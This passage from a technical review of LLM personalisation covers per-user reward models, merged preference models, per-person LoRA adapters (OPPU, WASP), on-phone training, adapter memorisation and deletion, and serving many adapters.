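Each φ scores answer y to request x on one reward dimension, and all users share the same dimensions. The coefficients c₁ to c_K are specific to user u. Suppose there are two dimensions, brevity and formality. Answer A scores 1 for brevity and 0 for formality, and answer B scores 0 for brevity and 1 for formality. A user with coefficients of 1 and 0.5 gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.5, and so should choose A 62% of the time. A user with coefficients of −1 and 0.5 should choose A only 18% of the time.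 In practice the dimensions are learned from data and seldom have such clear names.

This is a low-rank model in the same sense as LoRA. The full table of scores, with a row for each user and a column for each answer, is the product of two much smaller tables. The developer first fits the shared dimensions and the coefficients together, using feedback already collected from users. For a new user, the developer keeps the dimensions fixed and estimates only the K coefficients. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes the same division between many shared parameters and a short vector for each person.

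A personal reward only scores answers, so a language model still has to produce them. The simplest method is to generate several answers and return the one that scores highest for that user. Other methods use the scores to steer the model while it writes. Neither approach requires a separate language model for each person.

### How many comparisons are needed, and what they buy

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) estimate a new user's coefficients from 10 to 20 comparisons. For each comparison, their system picks the pair of answers about which the user's preference is most uncertain, given the choices so far. With 15 comparisons chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 chosen at random.

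Twenty-eight volunteers tested the method, each making 30 choices. The first 15 were used to estimate the coefficients. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and one adapted to them, and they picked the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially as the shared dimensions came from simulated users. However, the adapted answers may have won partly because of qualities that nearly everyone likes. Showing volunteers answers adapted to somebody else would have separated this effect from that of personalisation.

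Larger tests use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers in live conversations. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported predicting 71% of a new user's choices from about four examples, compared with 61% for a pooled reward model, but these figures are unreliable because of an error in its published code. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that the code left stray brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not the chosen ones, so a reward model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model from which LoRe starts. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the error had affected the published results.

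Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, got a small gain by training a model to adapt to new users. Their method searches for starting coefficients from which a single adjustment, based on a few of a person's choices, improves predictions of that person's other choices. On PRISM, it predicted 64.9% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for a pooled reward model and 63.1% for LoRe. With a newer underlying reward model, it reached 65.2%. On a set of Reddit summaries, with 50 comparisons from each new user, it beat pooling by just over one percentage point. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was only 38%, although some people will land in that tenth by chance when each has few test comparisons.

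Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the personal part of such a model improves its predictions. They split each user's coefficients into an average for the whole population and a personal deviation, fitted both, and then set the deviations to zero. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The population average predicted choices about three points better than the general reward model. For new users, fitting personal coefficients to 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons never beat using the population average, and with 5 it did about one point worse.

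This null result could mean that the method cannot detect personal tastes, so they also tested it on artificial users with known, opposed preferences. Each user's own coefficients predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared set. The method also recovered a preference they planted in the PRISM data. These tests make the null result informative, but it covers only one underlying reward model, whose internal features come from training on pooled data and may not represent the qualities on which individuals differ.

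Simulated users give a much more favourable picture. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, used three benchmarks whose artificial users have different tastes by design. A pooled reward model was right about 50% of the time on two of them, which is no better than guessing, and 58% on the third. Their own method reached between 61% and 75%. For each past comparison it makes a small change to one of the reward model's weight matrices:

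W′ = W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with higher scores, and η sets the size of the step. If the user had chosen the other answer, the change would have the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues also tried listing the past comparisons in the reward model's prompt. When they reversed all the choices, to describe a person with opposite tastes, about 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The model was evidently relying on the content of the past conversations and mostly ignoring which answers the person had liked.

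Personal rewards clearly work when users have opposed tastes and the comparisons reveal them. In the data from real people, though, most of what a reward model can predict seems to be shared across users. Even so, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers by a particular person's preferences, found that the best current models struggle.

### Personalized Soups

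An earlier approach changes the language model itself and doesn't need to infer users' preferences, because users state them. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) divided preferences into three dimensions, each with two opposed sides. An answer could suit a primary-school pupil or a PhD student in the field, be concise or give full background, and be friendly and funny or unfriendly. For each of the six sides, they trained a separate version of Tulu-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. They used LoRA for all the training and produced the preference data with GPT-4 instead of human judges.

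A user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers gets a weighted average of the three matching models, made at the time of use:

W = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + λ₃W₃

Model merging combines separately trained models by averaging their weights. The λs set each model's share of the average and add up to 1, so with three models, each might count for a third.

Merging is appealing because it reduces the number of models that must be trained. With n two-sided dimensions there are 2ⁿ combinations of preferences but only 2n sides, and the method trains one model per side. Three dimensions require 6 models for 8 combinations, which is a small saving, but ten dimensions require only 20 models for 1,024 combinations. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations doubled to 16, but they had to train only two more models.

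The main baseline was a single model trained with the user's three preferences written in its prompt and the three matching rewards averaged into one score. This "prompted multi-objective" model had to be trained on every combination of preferences, and retrained when the new styles were added. The other baselines were the original model, with and without the preferences in its prompt, a model given ordinary preference training for general quality, and one trained on example answers for each preference.

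For the evaluation, Jang and colleagues paired 50 open-ended prompts with the 8 combinations of preferences. A judge compared two methods' answers on each of the three dimensions, and the answer that won on more of them won overall. They did this once with GPT-4 as the judge and once with 24 crowdworkers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over its five opponents and excluding ties.

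| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Merged models | 55.2 | 55.3 |
| Prompted multi-objective model | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Training on example answers | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Preferences in the prompt only | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary preference training | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Original model | 44.0 | 42.4 |

GPT-4 ranked merging first, while the human judges ranked the prompted multi-objective model first and preferred it to merging in 56% of direct comparisons. The human ranking deserves more weight because the answers are meant to please people. The test also makes the trained models look somewhat better than they are, because Jang and colleagues used the same 50 prompts to decide which stage of training to keep. Still, both GPT-4 and the human judges preferred merging to ordinary preference training and to prompting alone. Merging appears to be a reasonably good approximation to training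 one model on every combination, and it requires less training.

When GPT-4 judged only which answer was better in general, ordinary preference training did best, and the models merged to follow personal preferences did about as well as the original model.

### Why averaging weights can work, and when it fails

It is not obvious that the average of two networks should do anything sensible. The reason it can work is that fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Write the two models as W₀ + Δ₁ and W₀ + Δ₂, where W₀ is the base model. For small changes, the network's output f is close to a straight-line function of the weights:

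f(W₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂) ≈ f(W₀) + λ₁f′Δ₁ + λ₂f′Δ₂

Here f′ is the rate at which the output changes with the weights. Each model's effect on the output is scaled by its λ, so adding half of the "concise" change to half of the "friendly" change gives a model that is somewhat concise and somewhat friendly.

The approximation breaks down when the changes are large, because the effect of one then depends on the other. It also fails for models that don't share a base model. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them would blend unrelated units. Even under ideal conditions, merging weakens each preference as the user asks for more of them, because the λs add up to 1. Opposed changes also cancel out.

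LoRA adds a complication. The change it makes is the product BA, and it matters whether one averages the products or the matrices. Averaging the matrices of two adapters equally gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine halves from different adapters, which were never trained together. Multiplying each adapter's two halves before averaging avoids these terms, but the resulting correction has a higher rank and takes more storage.

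Personalized Soups left open how to set the λs for someone who can't put their preferences into numbers. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer them from choices between pairs of answers. They trained 29 adapters for summarising radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories, each to maximise one measure of quality. Their method starts with equal coefficients and updates them by Bayesian inference after each choice. After 100 choices by simulated users, the resulting model beat an equal merge in 92% of decided comparisons on summaries, 77% on captions and 64% on stories. On all three tasks it was already ahead after 10 choices.

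Training a separate model on each simulated user's choices usually worked better still. With 100 choices, the merged model beat the separately trained one in only 38% of comparisons on summaries, 8% on captions and 36% on stories. With 500 choices, the merged model did better on summaries and equally well on stories, but still won only 16% of comparisons on captions. Merging avoids training a model for each person, but on some tasks the results are much worse.

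A more basic difficulty is that someone who cares twice as much about clarity as about style won't necessarily get the best result from a merge with coefficients in that ratio, since the merged model's behaviour may not change in proportion to its coefficients. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is optimal only if the best coefficients match the user's priorities. Some of their results suggest that they often don't. The simulated users often preferred answers produced with a simpler estimate of the coefficients, even though that estimate varied more from one small sample of choices to another. They also often preferred answers from a competing method that allowed negative coefficients, which push the model away from a trait, and that multiplied out the adapters before merging them.

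### Should models learn personal preferences at all?

Gârbacea argues that they should, and that pooling more carefully can't fix its problems. Part of the argument draws on Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, which work with scores and probabilities, but takes from it the lesson that every way of pooling favours someone.

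People can be in the minority on several matters at once. Suppose five independent questions of taste each divide people 60-40. A model that follows the majority on all five completely suits only 8% of people. Gârbacea concludes that personalisation could improve the service for everyone else without making it worse for that 8%, at least in style and level of detail.

Critics reply that pooled models already satisfy most of their users. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have nothing to compare these models with, and that averages hide the people the models serve badly. Both points are fair, but Eldagla and colleagues' results support the critics more than Gârbacea acknowledges, because improving the shared reward helped their predictions and adding personal rewards did not. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, but that benchmark mostly tests whether a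 model can predict labels and texts that a person produced, which is weak evidence about the answers that person would like to receive.

The main technical objection is that feedback from one person is sparse and noisy. How much this matters depends on what the feedback is about. Someone who prefers short answers might pick the shorter one only 70% of the time. After five comparisons between a short and a long answer, there would be a 16% chance that most of their choices favoured the long one, and after fifteen the chance would be 5%. If the system instead assumed that everyone shared the majority's taste, it would be wrong for 40% of people, so even five noisy choices are worth having. But this calculation assumes that the system already knows length is what matters and asks only about that. Ordinary feedback compares answers that differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, so each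 choice reveals far less about any one of them. It therefore helps to select the comparisons, as Shenfeld and colleagues do.

People are also inconsistent for good reasons. The same person may want a quick answer at work and a long one in the evening. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others depend on the situation, and that a system should treat the two differently and ask when it is unsure. That is sensible advice, but it makes the shortage of data worse, because the system now has to learn how each person's preferences vary from the same handful of choices. (Gârbacea also discusses filter bubbles and manipulation, which concern the effects of personalisation on people and society more than whether it can be done.)

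We can't easily tell how much real people disagree, because in most datasets few people judge the same answers. In PRISM, everyone held their own conversations, so no two people rated the same pair of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues had to add simulated judgements before they could use PRISM, and they call for a large dataset in which many people judge the same pairs.

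## How does one adapter per person work, and what does it gain?

Few people will compare pairs of chatbot answers, but most leave behind emails, reviews and ratings that a developer can use to fine-tune a model. The usual approach is to train a LoRA adapter on one person's history and use it only for that person. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

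### How OPPU works

OPPU begins by training the model on data from other people. For film tagging, for example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 3,200 film descriptions and the tags that other users had given them, then merged the result into the model's weights and froze those weights. This stage trained the model to use the list of tags and the required answer format, but included no data from the person it would serve. Without this stage, a personal adapter would have to learn the task as well as the person's tastes, and nobody could tell which of the two explained an improvement.

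Each user then gets a new adapter, of rank 8, on the query and value matrices. Training makes two or three passes through the user's history and treats each past record as an example. It lowers this loss:

L(Aᵤ, Bᵤ) = − Σ log P(y | x; W + (α/r)BᵤAᵤ)

The sum runs over the records in user u's history. For film tagging, x is a film's description and y is the tag the user chose. Training changes only Aᵤ and Bᵤ, not the shared weights W. When the user makes a request, the system loads their adapter on top of the shared model. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, put the size of an OPPU adapter at 4.19 million parameters per user.

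This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss applied to one person's data. It doesn't reward the adapter for learning what sets that person apart, so the adapter may also learn habits that most users share and that the first stage missed.

Some histories are plain text, with no pairs of inputs and outputs. In LaMP's tweet task, for instance, the model must rewrite a sentence as the user would tweet it, but the history contains only finished tweets. OPPU then trains the adapter to predict each token of a past text from the tokens before it:

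L(Aᵤ, Bᵤ) = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; W + (α/r)BᵤAᵤ)

The adapter learns how the person writes and relies on the shared model to know how to paraphrase.

Tan and colleagues tested how much the pairs matter by training adapters on only half of each record. On film tagging, the shared model chose the user's tag 47.8% of the time, and adapters trained on full records raised this to 60.0%. Adapters trained on just the descriptions or just the tags reached 48.6% and 49.9%, respectively. Half a record shows which films a person watches or which tags they like, but not which tag they give to which film. Training on half-records hurt performance less when the task was writing titles for scholarly papers.

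### What OPPU gained

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B and the seven public tasks in the then-current version of the LaMP benchmark. For each task, Tan and colleagues tested the 100 users with the longest histories. The average history ranged from 56 records for film tags to 960 for product ratings. In the table, "retrieval" means the prompt included the four past records most relevant to the request. Higher scores are better except for ratings, where lower is better.

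| Task and metric | Test questions | Shared model | Adapter | Retrieval | Adapter and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 123 | .659 | .683 | .691 | .723 |
| News categories (accuracy) | 6,033 | .787 | .810 | .832 | .838 |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 3,302 | .478 | .600 | .622 | .645 |
| Product ratings (MAE) | 112 | .223 | .179 | .232 | .223 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 6,275 | .186 | .191 | .198 | .199 |
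| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 107 | .476 | .519 | .499 | .526 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 109 | .527 | .539 | .562 | .581 |

The adapter helped on every task, but by very different amounts. Film tagging gained 12 percentage points, while the headline score rose only from .186 to .191. Film tagging suits the method because people have stable tagging habits. One user in the study often chose the tag "based on a book", and the adapter learned to do the same. A headline's words depend mostly on the article, so the journalist's habits have less effect on a score that counts shared words.

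Four of the tasks had only about one test question per user, so their results are fragile. On citations, the adapter produced three more correct answers out of 123. On product ratings, it reduced the total error over 112 reviews from about 25 stars to about 20.

Combining the adapter with retrieval usually worked best. Averaged over the seven tasks, the combination scored 1.9% higher than the adapter alone and 2.5% higher than retrieval alone, in relative terms. Tan and colleagues also tried adding a profile, a short summary of the user's history written by another language model. The adapter with a profile scored 4.6% higher than the adapter without one, and 7.2% higher than the profile without the adapter. An adapter, a profile and one retrieved record together gave the best results on citations (.797) and product ratings (.143). The adapter helped less with more retrieved records, presumably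 because the prompt then contained more of what it had learned.

Retrieval depends on finding a past record that resembles the request. Tan and colleagues tested what happens without one by keeping only the 100 records in each history that were least similar to the request. Retrieving one record then did no better than the shared model on paper titles and worse on citations, where accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.6%. The adapter's accuracy on citations stayed at 68.3%, and it scored .493 on titles, compared with .476 for the shared model. Retrieval still beat the adapter on tweets, by .543 to .528, but the average tweet history had only 121 items, so keeping 100 can't have removed much. The test supports the view that an adapter learns general habits from a whole history, though the evidence comes from the tasks with the fewest questions.

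### Newer models and other users

Two groups have since repeated OPPU's personal stage on newer models. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) used SmolLM3-3B, with one retrieved record in every prompt. It again found a large gain on film tagging, from 36.1% to 48.8%. On the other tasks, scores rose by 0.6 points for news categories and by 0.001 for headlines, and fell slightly for tweets and paper titles.

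The gain on film tagging was also very uneven across users. It was 12.7 points over all test questions, but only 3.0 points when Geyko and colleagues averaged the gains of individual users. Users with long histories supply most of the test questions, so they have the most influence on the first figure. Users with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points on average, while the eight users with 100 or more gained 17. OPPU's original result covers the same number of questions, so it probably has the same imbalance.

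Geyko and colleagues also trained each user's adapter on somebody else's history. These adapters still gained 1.2 points averaged over all questions and 1.0 averaged over users. Most of the improvement from a person's own history was therefore specific to that person, but for the average user about a third of it could have come from extra training on the task.

The other repetition is in *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen2.5-7B and didn't restrict the test to people with the longest histories. With randomly chosen users, OPPU raised accuracy from 68.8% to 86.0% on news categories and from 45.9% to 50.6% on film tags. With users chosen for being unlike those in the training data, accuracy rose by 13.5 points on film tags but fell by 3.5 points on news categories. The average ROUGE-1 over six writing tasks barely changed for either set of users.

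The gains on classification therefore depend heavily on which people are tested, and the gains on writing are close to zero in both repetitions. This kind of adapter seems most useful to someone who repeatedly makes the same type of choice.

### Adapters for writing style

The LaMP writing tasks use very short texts, which may show little of a writer's style. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) tested adapters on whole paragraphs. Its system, InMyStyle, rewrites an AI-edited paragraph in the user's own style.

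Chakravorty took 487 paragraphs from about 36 scientific papers by one author and had three small language models paraphrase each one. A program then made some of the paraphrases more machine-like, for instance by changing "use" to "utilize". This gave 1,461 training and test pairs, with the paraphrase as the input and the author's original as the desired output. The loss covers only the author's words, so the adapter doesn't learn to write like the paraphrases. All versions of a paragraph went into the same set, either training or test, so no test answer appeared in the training data.

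Chakravorty trained rank-8 adapters for four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and tested them on 219 paraphrases of 73 unseen paragraphs. The overall score barely varied with model size, ranging from 0.689 to 0.695 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training took under 10 minutes for the smallest model and 68 minutes for the largest.

However, the measure is a poor guide to personal style. It gives a quarter of its weight to preserving the content of the input. A system that returned the input unchanged would get full marks for that and half marks for two other components, scoring 0.35 before authorship or closeness to the original paragraph was counted. The component that best captures personal style is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the author wrote the text. That estimate ranged from 0.51 to 0.53, so the classifier was almost evenly split on whether the rewritten paragraphs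 were the author's or a machine's.

InMyStyle was better at removing signs of machine editing. Five chatbots rated how AI-generated each text seemed, from 0 to 10. On average, they gave the author's paragraphs 3.5, InMyStyle's rewrites 5.3 and the paraphrases 6.9. Model size did seem to help here, as the average for the rewrites fell from 6.2 with the smallest model to 4.5 with the largest. Chakravorty didn't test the models without adapters or with examples of the author's prose in the prompt, so the adapter's share of this improvement is unknown. The papers also had co-authors and reviewers, so they aren't a pure sample of one person's style.

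### Preferences that change

OPPU treats a person's history as a fixed set of examples, but people's tastes change. Retraining the adapter from time to time can help, but it takes more compute as the history grows and gives an opinion from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday.

WASP updates the adapter without going back over old records. It stores a summary of each user as a set of numbers, Z, whose size never changes. When a new batch of interactions arrives, WASP starts from a mixture of the user's last summary and a generic one:

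Z = (1 − Λ)Z₀ + ΛZₜ₋₁

Z₀ is the generic summary, Zₜ₋₁ is the one left by the previous update, and Λ is a learned setting that controls how much of Zₜ₋₁ to keep. A hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of another network, uses the new interactions to revise the summary and then produces a new LoRA adapter from it. The developers train the hypernetwork in advance on many users, so updating one person's adapter requires no further training.

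WASP also avoids needless updates. For each new interaction, it measures how well the personalised model predicted the user's response compared with the shared model. It adds up the shortfalls and updates the adapter only when the total passes a threshold.

Xie, Liao and colleagues tested WASP on product reviews and paper abstracts in the order in which people wrote them. After each batch, the model had to write the items in the next one. On reviews, the shared model's ROUGE-1 was .279, an OPPU adapter retrained on the whole history at every step reached .326, and WASP reached .336. On abstracts, the same three scored .399, .392 and .405. A version of WASP that saw only the first batch scored .329 on reviews, so most of the benefit there came from that batch. On abstracts it scored .401, so the later updates added more than the first batch did, but the whole gain was under .01. Once a history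 reached 20,000 tokens, an OPPU update took over 100 times as much computation as a WASP update. WASP's storage stayed at 8.7 megabytes per user.

Reviews rarely show clearly that someone has changed their mind, so Xie, Liao and colleagues also invented users who liked or disliked four film genres. A first batch of ratings established these tastes. A second batch reversed some, confirmed others and left the rest out. The model then had to say whether the user would like a new film, with these results:

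| Genre in the second batch | Shared model | OPPU, retrained | WASP, first batch only | WASP, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | .510 | .783 | .993 | 1.000 |
| Reversed | .513 | .514 | .010 | 1.000 |
| Left out | .510 | .647 | .993 | .997 |

As one would expect, OPPU could do no better than chance on reversed genres, because its training data contained two ratings for the old taste and two for the new one, with nothing to mark which were more recent. WASP followed the change and retained the tastes for genres that the second batch left out. But this was an easy case for WASP, which had trained on 96,000 artificial histories of the same form. Real changes of taste are seldom so clear, and the modest benefit of updating on real reviews better indicates what to expect.

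### Training an adapter on a phone

OPPU's personal stage needs only one person's data, so in principle it can run on that person's device. Geyko and colleagues tried this on an iPhone 17 Pro with SmolLM3-3B, a model with three billion weights.

Memory was the first obstacle, because iOS shuts down any app that uses more than about 6 of the phone's 12 gigabytes. Geyko and colleagues stored the frozen weights at 4 bits each, about a quarter of the usual space. They also discarded most of the intermediate results of each training step and recomputed them when needed. With both measures, training on examples of 1,024 tokens took 4.1 gigabytes. Without the recomputation, iOS stopped the app at 512 tokens. A model with eight billion weights could train only on examples shorter than nearly all the product reviews in the test.

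Training time was proportional to the amount of text, at about 0.011 seconds per token. Three passes over a history of 405 product reviews took 1.9 hours, and 987 reviews took 7.3 hours. The adapter accounted for at most 7% of the work in each step, because every example still passes forwards and backwards through the whole frozen model. A smaller rank therefore saves little time. Adapting only the last 18 of the model's 36 layers cut the time by about 40%, because the backward pass could stop halfway. In a separate test on film tags, adapters on only those 18 layers kept 88% of the gain measured over all questions but only 64% of the average gain per user.

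The phone soon became hot and slowed from 166 tokens per second to between 83 and 89, with half of the drop in the first six minutes. Every schedule with pauses for cooling completed fewer steps per hour than continuous training.

On battery power, training on the 405 reviews used 47% of a full charge. Training on a history of 550 reviews used 80%, and in two attempts that started at 85% charge, the phone shut down just before training finished. Training on the longest history drained a full battery a little over halfway through. iOS also required the app to stay open with the screen on, so nobody could use the phone for anything else during training. These figures include a repair that Geyko and colleagues made to MLX, Apple's software for running and training models. MLX had a fast routine for the backward pass, but it contained errors and MLX never called it. Repairing it made training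 1.47 times faster and cut the energy needed by a third.

Adapters trained on the phone were about as good as those trained on a server. On film tagging, phone-trained adapters raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6%, and server-trained ones raised it from 36.1% to 48.8%. Film histories are much shorter than review histories. The median user had 36 records, and training took a median of three minutes. However, people with histories that short gained little from an adapter, and the adapters of those who gained the most took the longest to train.

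### Ownership and what stays on the device

Tan and colleagues argue that a personal adapter lets people own their model and reduces the need to share their data. Whether it does depends on where the data and adapter are kept and where training happens. Geyko and colleagues tested an arrangement in which the history, the training and the finished adapter all stay on the phone. This protects data better than federated training, in which devices send updates to a server, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct private data from those updates. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) notes that a provider that receives neither the history nor the trained adapter can't use them directly.

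If the shared model runs on a company's servers, the company needs the adapter to apply it and sees every request. Retrieval and profiles reveal more, since they put parts of the person's history, or a summary of it, in the prompt. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and advise people who care most about privacy to use the adapter alone, though this gives up the best scores. A person who runs everything locally can add retrieval and profiles without sending that history to a company, and Geyko and colleagues used retrieved records on the phone, but the model must be small enough to fit on the device.

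The first stage of OPPU is also less private than the second. It trains the shared model on other people's histories, so one person's privacy may depend on others having given up some of theirs.

A user who owns a LoRA adapter can use it only with the model it was made for, because the adapter is a correction to that model's weights. If the provider replaces the model, the user needs a new adapter and must still have their history to train it on.

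### What an adapter can memorise and reveal

An adapter may not be safe to share even though it contains no readable text, because it can memorise its training data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much one can hold. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. A random sequence has no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict it by storing it. Each sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If the trained model assigns a sequence probability p, encoding the sequence with the model takes −log₂ p bits, and the difference from 704 bits is the amount memorised.

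A LoRA adapter's capacity is unlikely to prevent it from memorising much of what a person has written. LoRA adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number on a very small model, and 2 to 2.5 bits on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. At 2 bits, a rank-16 adapter on every matrix of a seven-billion-weight model could hold about 10 megabytes. Adapters on the attention matrices alone stored much less, 0.53 bits per number on the 0.5-billion-weight model, but even at that rate an OPPU adapter would hold about 280 kilobytes. The longest histories in OPPU's experiment, the product ratings, come to around 200,000 tokens, or perhaps 800 kilobytes of plain text, and ordinary text compresses to a small fraction of its size.

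Ordinary training doesn't use all of this capacity, but it can store private details. Tan, Du and Feng planted made-up secrets in the data for a simple question-answering task and measured how well the adapter had learned them. When an eight-digit number appeared once, the adapter stored 4.5 of its 26.4 bits, which leaves about four million possible numbers. When it appeared 16 times, the adapter stored 23.8 bits, which leaves about six. People repeat their addresses, account numbers and illnesses, so these details are most at risk. Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets, because the model learns only from answers it produces itself and it almost never guessed the secrets.

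The evidence on how readily models reproduce their training text is more reassuring. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each one generate 1,000 texts freely, and ran plagiarism-detection software on the results. When full fine-tuning used data that repeated each example 20 times, the software flagged over half of the texts as paraphrases of the training data, but it flagged almost none after LoRA training.

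The two findings are compatible, because Wang and Li searched freely generated output for training text, while Tan, Du and Feng measured how probable a secret became when the model was given the exact question. A model may rarely produce a detail in free generation but still give it in response to a direct question. Neither study tested an adapter trained on one real person's history, which is the case that matters here, so the low plagiarism figures are not enough reason to treat LoRA as a privacy safeguard.

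An adapter may reveal information even if nobody runs it. *W2T* (2026), which studies how to infer what an adapter does from its weights, warns that such methods could eventually support large-scale profiling of other people's adapters.

An adapter can also disclose private information without an attack. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* points out that the same adapted weights apply to all of a person's future tasks. A detail from a message to a doctor could influence a letter to an employer. By contrast, a system that uses retrieval can at least check which records it puts in the prompt.

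Differential privacy, the standard technical protection, is a poor fit for an adapter trained on one person's data. It limits each person's influence on training and adds random noise, so that the resulting weights would be nearly as likely if that person had not taken part. This makes sense for an adapter that many people share, but hiding a person's whole contribution to their own adapter would remove the personalisation. A developer could protect individual records instead, but a fact that recurs throughout the person's history would need protection across all the records that mention it.

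### Deleting a person's data

Personal adapters have their clearest advantage when someone wants their data deleted. When a developer trains a shared model on thousands of people's data, everyone's data affects the same weights, and the only sure way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the model without their data. If that data has affected only a separate adapter, deleting the adapter file is enough.

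*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft AI around this idea. All users share a frozen base model and four adapters, trained without user data, for subjects such as programming and security. Everything specific to a person is in one folder of 2 to 5 megabytes. It contains a rank-4 adapter, settings that favour some shared adapters over others, and adjustments to the model's internal activity that alter its style.

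They tested the system with four invented users and two models, and compared its output without the personal folder to a stored sample from the unpersonalised system. The two matched closely enough in 82% of checks on one model and 89% on the other. The shared weights had never changed and the model's output varies randomly between runs, so the failed checks don't mean that traces of the user remained. The guarantee that no traces remain comes from the system's design, and the checks add little to it. The pass rate depends mostly on how much variation the check allows. A stricter limit lowered it to 24% and 17%, and a looser one raised it to 97% and 99%.

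The guarantee covers only the copies that the operator deletes. Schneider and colleagues warn that keeping everything about a person in one folder also makes it easier to steal, and that a thief could load it on a public copy of the base model. They recommend encryption and limits on access. The guarantee would also fail if the operator had used the person's data to improve the shared adapters.

Deleting one message is harder than deleting all of a person's data, because training spreads each message's effect across the adapter. The user can train a new adapter on the remaining history, which takes minutes for a short history and hours for a long one. With WASP, the system would have to restart from the generic summary and reprocess the remaining interactions in order. Both methods need the rest of the history, so someone who discards old messages for privacy can no longer remove just one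 of them from the adapter.

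## Does every person need a separate adapter?

An OPPU adapter's 4.19 million numbers take up only 8.4 megabytes, but adapters for a million users would need 8.4 terabytes of storage, and adapters for a billion would need 8.4 petabytes. A rank-64 adapter on every matrix of the seven-billion-weight Mistral-7B holds 168 million numbers, and a billion such adapters would need 336 petabytes. A large company could store a billion of the smaller adapters, but it would also have to train them, retrain them as people's histories grew, and load the right one for each request.

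### Running many adapters on one model

A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, is efficient only when it handles many requests at once. It can then read each weight matrix from memory once and apply it to the whole batch. Serving software therefore keeps each user's adapter separate from W. For an input x from user u, a layer computes

y = Wx + (α/r)BᵤAᵤx

*InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how the server computes the first term for all requests together, then computes the second term separately for each request and adds it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that different users' adapters can't be part of the shared multiplication, so they need special GPU routines.

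The second term involves little arithmetic, but the GPU must read a whole adapter from memory to serve one request. *ALTO* (2026), which presents a system for training many adapters at once, found that arithmetic limits the speed of the shared part, while memory bandwidth limits that of the adapters.

*S-LoRA* (2023) showed that one GPU could serve thousands of adapters. The system keeps them all in the server's main memory and copies only those used by current requests to the GPU. There, adapters share a pool of memory with the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text of each conversation. S-LoRA handled up to four times as many requests per second as other software of the time.

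GPU memory is the main limit. A thousand OPPU adapters take up 8.4 gigabytes, more than half as much as a seven-billion-weight model. This leaves less room for the KV cache, so the GPU can handle fewer requests at once. SGLang, a widely used serving program, allows only eight different adapters per batch by default. Small adapters also slow down when they share a batch with larger ones, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). If the base model is a mixture-of-experts, tokens in the same batch need different experts as well as different adapters, and the developers of vLLM (2026), another serving program, had to write a new routine to handle this. *LoRazor* (2026) reduces the load by releasing a request's adapter partway through the answer.

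Most of this software was built for adapters that each serve a task or a company, so many requests use the same one. With an adapter per person, nearly every request in a batch needs a different adapter, which may then go unused for hours until its owner returns. This gives developers a reason to share as much as possible between users.

### Assembling an adapter from other people's

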